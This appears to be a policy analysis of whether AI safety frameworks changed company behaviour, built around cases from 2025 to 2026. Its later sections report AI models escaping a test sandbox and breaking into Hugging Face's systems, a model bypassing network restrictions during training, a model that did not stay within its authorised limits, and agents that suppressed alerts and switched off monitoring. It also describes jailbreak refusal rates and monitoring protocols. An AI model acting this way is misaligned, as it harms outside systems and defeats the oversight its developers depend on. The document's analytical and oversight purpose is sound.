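They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told roughly half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems, most based on cases developers had discussed online, and for each chose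 between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 problems. In one problem, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. About one in ten professionals would have taken the data home, whether they had seen the code (5 of 49) or not (6 of 56).

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might have found an effect. With groups this small, the true difference in the data case could be as much as about 12 percentage points in either direction. The study would probably not have detected the effect of a code that halved the number of people who took data home. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to that message, not whether ethical guidance works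 at all. People may also answer a questionnaire more ethically than they act under a deadline.

The study was a variation on Cleek and Leonard's 1998 experiment with business students, which also found no significant effect. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 version since. Of the other studies from outside computing that McNamara and colleagues cite, several found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and one more found no effect. In a 2018 NC State press release, Murphy-Hill called keeping a good code admirable but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

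One possible answer came from the same experiment. Another of its problems resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected a test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, and students who didn't mention it were more willing to. The researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who followed the news may already have been more careful. Showing people in staff training what happened when someone broke a similar rule would still be easy to try.

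The result applies most directly to professional guidelines such as the Foresight Guidelines, which also rely on individuals to read general principles and act on them. It applies less to frontier safety frameworks, which can require a test by a certain date, name the person who must review it and block a release until that person signs. These requirements don't depend on an engineer remembering the text. But where a framework leaves someone to judge what is "meaningful" or "acceptable", that person is in much the same position as the developers who could consult the ACM code.

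Researchers could test this directly by giving experienced safety staff the same ambiguous test results for an imaginary model, with a precise threshold for some and a vague one for others, and comparing how many would hold back the release. This would still measure stated intentions, but it would show whether the drafters' wording affects the people who apply it.

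## Checking what companies did when the rules applied

A company can score well for a framework that has never stopped it from doing anything it wanted to do. Better evidence comes from the occasions when a test result or an accident brought the rules into play. Three questions help to judge each one:

- Did the company's framework require the action?
- Did the action cost the company something, such as time, sales or computing power?
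- Would the company probably have done the same without the rule?

The best evidence that a rule works would be a burdensome step that the framework required and the company would otherwise have skipped. Nobody can rerun events without the rule, so any answer to the third question is a judgement. That judgement can draw on whether the company cited the rule at the time, what other pressures it faced, and whether a company with no such rule did the same.

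### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections from its third safety level, ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy at the time called for these protections because staff could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though they had not established that it could. The protections included filters that blocked such help in conversations and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights.

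The framework required this step, which had drawbacks, since filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. The usual alternative explanations are fairly weak here, because Anthropic had not had a public accident and California had not yet passed SB 53. Reputation is the best alternative, because Anthropic presents itself as a careful company, but the written rule probably determined which protections it introduced and when.

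The rule changed what Anthropic did, but the company had first made the rule easier to meet. Earlier that month, it had removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in hacking ability. Within days the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that this rating required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so this was also the first alleged breach of that law.

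The contested clause is in a table of what must happen once a model reaches High. For hacking, OpenAI calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" in any "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do. According to a neighbouring column, the rule is there because a model that could get round OpenAI's controls, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", might leave the company unable to track any other danger.

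The Midas Project interpreted the rules to mean that a High rating alone triggers the safeguards, because the column listing them contains no condition about autonomy. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

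The Midas Project's reading fits the rest of the document better. The framework lists ways to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and one is to show that the model can't carry out tasks by itself. If the safeguards applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI would have had little reason to list a lack of autonomy as a way of meeting them. On this reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's limits, but it would have had to present the evidence in a safeguards report.

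That evidence might have been hard to produce. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model for "long-running tasks" involving research and tool use. The two statements are compatible, because a long programming job is much less demanding than an unaided cyberattack, but they leave only a narrow basis for an exemption.

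The clause also helps OpenAI by covering only large-scale use inside the company, not sales to customers. Whether OpenAI broke it therefore depends partly on how heavily staff were using the model, which outsiders couldn't see. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI delayed full access for customers who wanted to run the model automatically at scale, and offered the riskier hacking uses only to vetted security professionals. Those limits cost some sales, but they addressed only misuse by customers, not misalignment.

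### Similar complaints about xAI and Google

xAI's framework of August 2025 had a threshold that left much less room for interpretation. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model for coding. A precise number therefore moved the argument from whether the model had crossed the line to whether the line covered the model. A drafter can prevent this by listing any exempt models next to the number.

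The complaint about Google is harder to assess. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the earlier evaluations still applied, then said that Google had carried out additional ones. Google may have done all the testing its framework required, but outsiders could not check because it published none of the new results.

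Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which brought all these complaints, so she is not a neutral judge of them. The scores and the companies' replies are still useful because readers can compare them with the wording of each framework.

### What OpenAI's rules missed before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

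OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High. At that level, the framework requires strong security during development, protection against misuse before release, and the disputed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. It isn't clear that a test counts as internal use, so the misalignment safeguards, which mattered most here, may not have applied to the test where the accident happened.

Monitoring had the same gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused on models its staff were using and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according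 to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, so customers were using its models under tighter controls than its own testers were. The framework makes such a gap likely because it calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. That version needs the strongest containment, and rule writers could require that containment for every test of a dangerous ability, whatever the model's current rating.

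### Whether the July models had already reached Critical

Several people outside OpenAI argued that the incident should have triggered the stronger rule for the Critical level, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes three of them. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode and Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

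A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnson conceded that the flaws used in July might not have been severe enough to meet the first definition. One break-in also doesn't show that a model can attack many systems. The second definition fits better, though OpenAI could dispute whether the attack was new and how well defended the target was.

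OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but promised a technical report. On 7 August it wrote that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical. It later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, which implies that it had not given the unreleased July model that rating either. A short public explanation at the time would have been much more convincing, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to prefer the lower rating.

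Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, has described that problem. In Gallagher's account, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the more a company stands to lose if a model crosses a threshold, the less an outsider can rely on the company's word that the model is below it.

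The incident also weakened OpenAI's February argument that the misalignment safeguards weren't required because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The July models reportedly worked by themselves for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

### What OpenAI paused, and what it cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

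OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

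OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. That is about a sixth of the combined total and a smaller share of everything the company runs, so The Next Web overstates it by describing it as a fifth of the machine. The company told reporters that it would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

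The pauses were costly, but the framework did not clearly require them. OpenAI rated the July models High, and under the framework a High rating never leads to a halt. The company wrote that it needed to go beyond its current framework, and on 18 August it announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. That may be true of the later measures, but the first pause began straight after the breach, and almost any company would have stopped using a test system that had just failed in this way.

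### The end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI had also dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. The Next Web reports that the company described this as streamlining ahead of a possible public share sale. According to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, other groups took over the team's duties.

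OpenAI's answer could be correct. Safety staff who work inside the research groups may notice problems sooner than a separate team would, and OpenAI spent more on monitoring after the change. But a separate team has less reason to want a model released on time, and the company gave up that independence as its models approached the highest threshold.

Dissolving the team did not by itself violate the framework, because it gives the central role to the Safety Advisory Group. A company can therefore disband the team that does most of the work without changing its published rules. A framework could prevent this by naming the office that runs the tests and requiring the company to announce any change in that office's staff or powers.

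### Rating Astra Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident, might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

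The framework required extra safeguards for Astra even before a final rating, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as one of the framework's requirements. The duty to halt would apply only if Astra reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both confirmed the Critical rating and declared the company's safeguards good enough for release.

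The duty to halt therefore never visibly applied. OpenAI had continued some training of Astra under the new controls, and it restarted its largest run, for future versions of the model, four days before it announced the rating. In its defence, OpenAI had acted since 7 August largely as if the model were Critical. But a company that confirms a rating only when its safeguards are ready will never have to halt. OpenAI also rated Astra under the 2025 definition, although it had expected to update the framework first.

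OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring because about one attempt in twelve still got past the model's refusals.

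Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted these restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI also warned customers that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to hacking.

OpenAI would probably have delayed Astra somewhat even without a framework, since it was already repairing its research systems after July. The speed and form of the announcement are harder to explain without one. The framework gave staff a name for what they had found and a list of the duties that followed, and the company told the public within a day. It might otherwise have made the same repairs quietly.

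### GPT-6.1 Astra and an eleven-day stop

OpenAI showed restraint twice more in the autumn. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed a network restriction and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

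Keeping a finished model off the market is the most expensive step in any of these cases, though OpenAI could go on selling the original Astra. The framework probably required OpenAI to hold the new model back. OpenAI would need strong evidence that a model as good at hacking as its predecessor wouldn't cause severe harm by itself, and a tendency to exceed its authority would undermine that evidence. But OpenAI referred to its "safety standards" in general, which by then included many requirements missing from the 2025 text. It also had a business reason to wait, because few companies would want to give such a model access to their files and accounts.

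### Anthropic's pauses without a hacking threshold

Anthropic is a useful comparison because its current policy has no threshold for hacking. In July it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. By the end of that month, Anthropic had disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

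None of Anthropic's thresholds clearly required it to pause. Two companies with different rules had similar accidents and responded in similar ways, which suggests the accidents were the main cause of the summer's pauses. This is only one comparison, though, and Anthropic paused after OpenAI had made pausing look normal.

### The answers compared

| Case | Did the framework require it? | Did it cost the company something? | Would it have happened anyway? |
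|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, because staff could not rule out the threshold | Yes, in computing power and blocked questions | Probably not at that time or in that form |
| Limits on GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Protection against misuse, yes; misalignment safeguards, disputed | Some sales; nothing for the disputed safeguards | The limits on risky uses, probably |
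| OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026 | Not clearly, at a High rating | Yes, in delayed research and extra monitoring | Probably |
| Slowdown and restricted release of Astra, August and September 2026 | Yes, extra safeguards; the duty to halt never visibly applied | Yes, in delay and limited access | Some delay, yes; the prompt announcement, probably not |
| OpenAI's 11-day stop, September 2026 | Probably only in part | Yes | Probably |
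| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Probably | Yes, a planned release | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Not clearly | Yes, several weeks of some work | Yes, since no rule clearly required them |

Only the Opus 4 safeguards and parts of the Astra case come close to the ideal evidence. In both, staff applied a rule because they could not rule out a danger, and they did so before the model had caused any public harm. Companies gave up at least as much when they paused after accidents, but those pauses are weaker evidence about whether the frameworks change practice.

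### Other reasons for restraint

Fear of liability probably mattered, but California's formal investigation can't have caused OpenAI's first pause, which came before the investigation opened in August. The penalties in SB 53 are also a weak explanation. Gallagher compares the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion early in the year. The penalty is about 0.00014 per cent of that valuation. The general law was a more serious threat, because a company whose software breaks into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits whether or not it has a framework.

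A desire for good publicity explains the announcements better than it explains the spending. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to tell the public it is being careful, but less reason to spend heavily on monitoring that outsiders can't see. However, the 20 per cent figure comes from OpenAI itself, and nobody has checked it.

Businesses that give an agent access to their systems want it to stay within its instructions, which was a reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But security firms wanted Astra's full abilities, and the restrictions made it less useful to them.

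Pressure from staff may have contributed to the pauses, but this is hard to establish. Pachocki, who helped explain OpenAI's pauses to reporters, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement along with more than a thousand other people. But none of the companies has said that it paused because of employee demands.

These pressures can also work through a written rule. An engineer who wants to delay a model has a stronger case if she can point to a published threshold, and a lawyer can warn that breaking the rule would look bad in court. The rule may then affect the decision even if nobody would have obeyed it for its own sake.

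### California's lawsuit and the changes of late 2026

The first major enforcement action came on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident. His office had served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says the company has not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

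California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Both are much older and broader than SB 53. The state probably chose them partly because they don't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. They also allow stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

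OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta counts 80 known incidents in all. No court has yet tested his allegations.

The suit makes vague promises riskier than they are under SB 53 alone. The state argues that OpenAI deceived the public with general assurances of strict controls and constant oversight. If a court agrees, a company could not protect itself just by leaving specific commitments out of its framework.

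OpenAI had meanwhile asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be sincere, but it also serves OpenAI's interests. The company has just taken on expensive safeguards, and a stricter law would impose similar costs on its rivals.

OpenAI also kept changing its practices. Its November document says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. ITHome adds that a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures address the gaps exposed in July, but monitoring has already had failures. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents inside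 the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

The document sets a weaker requirement for checking the results than the 2025 framework does. It says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements, whereas the framework has the group review a report on every covered model. A policy post does not replace the framework, but the rewritten framework will show whether the group must still review every report.

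The lawsuit could also help to show whether OpenAI would have paused anyway. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the state can ask for those records. They might show whether staff were discussing the framework, legal advice or the news coverage when they decided to pause.
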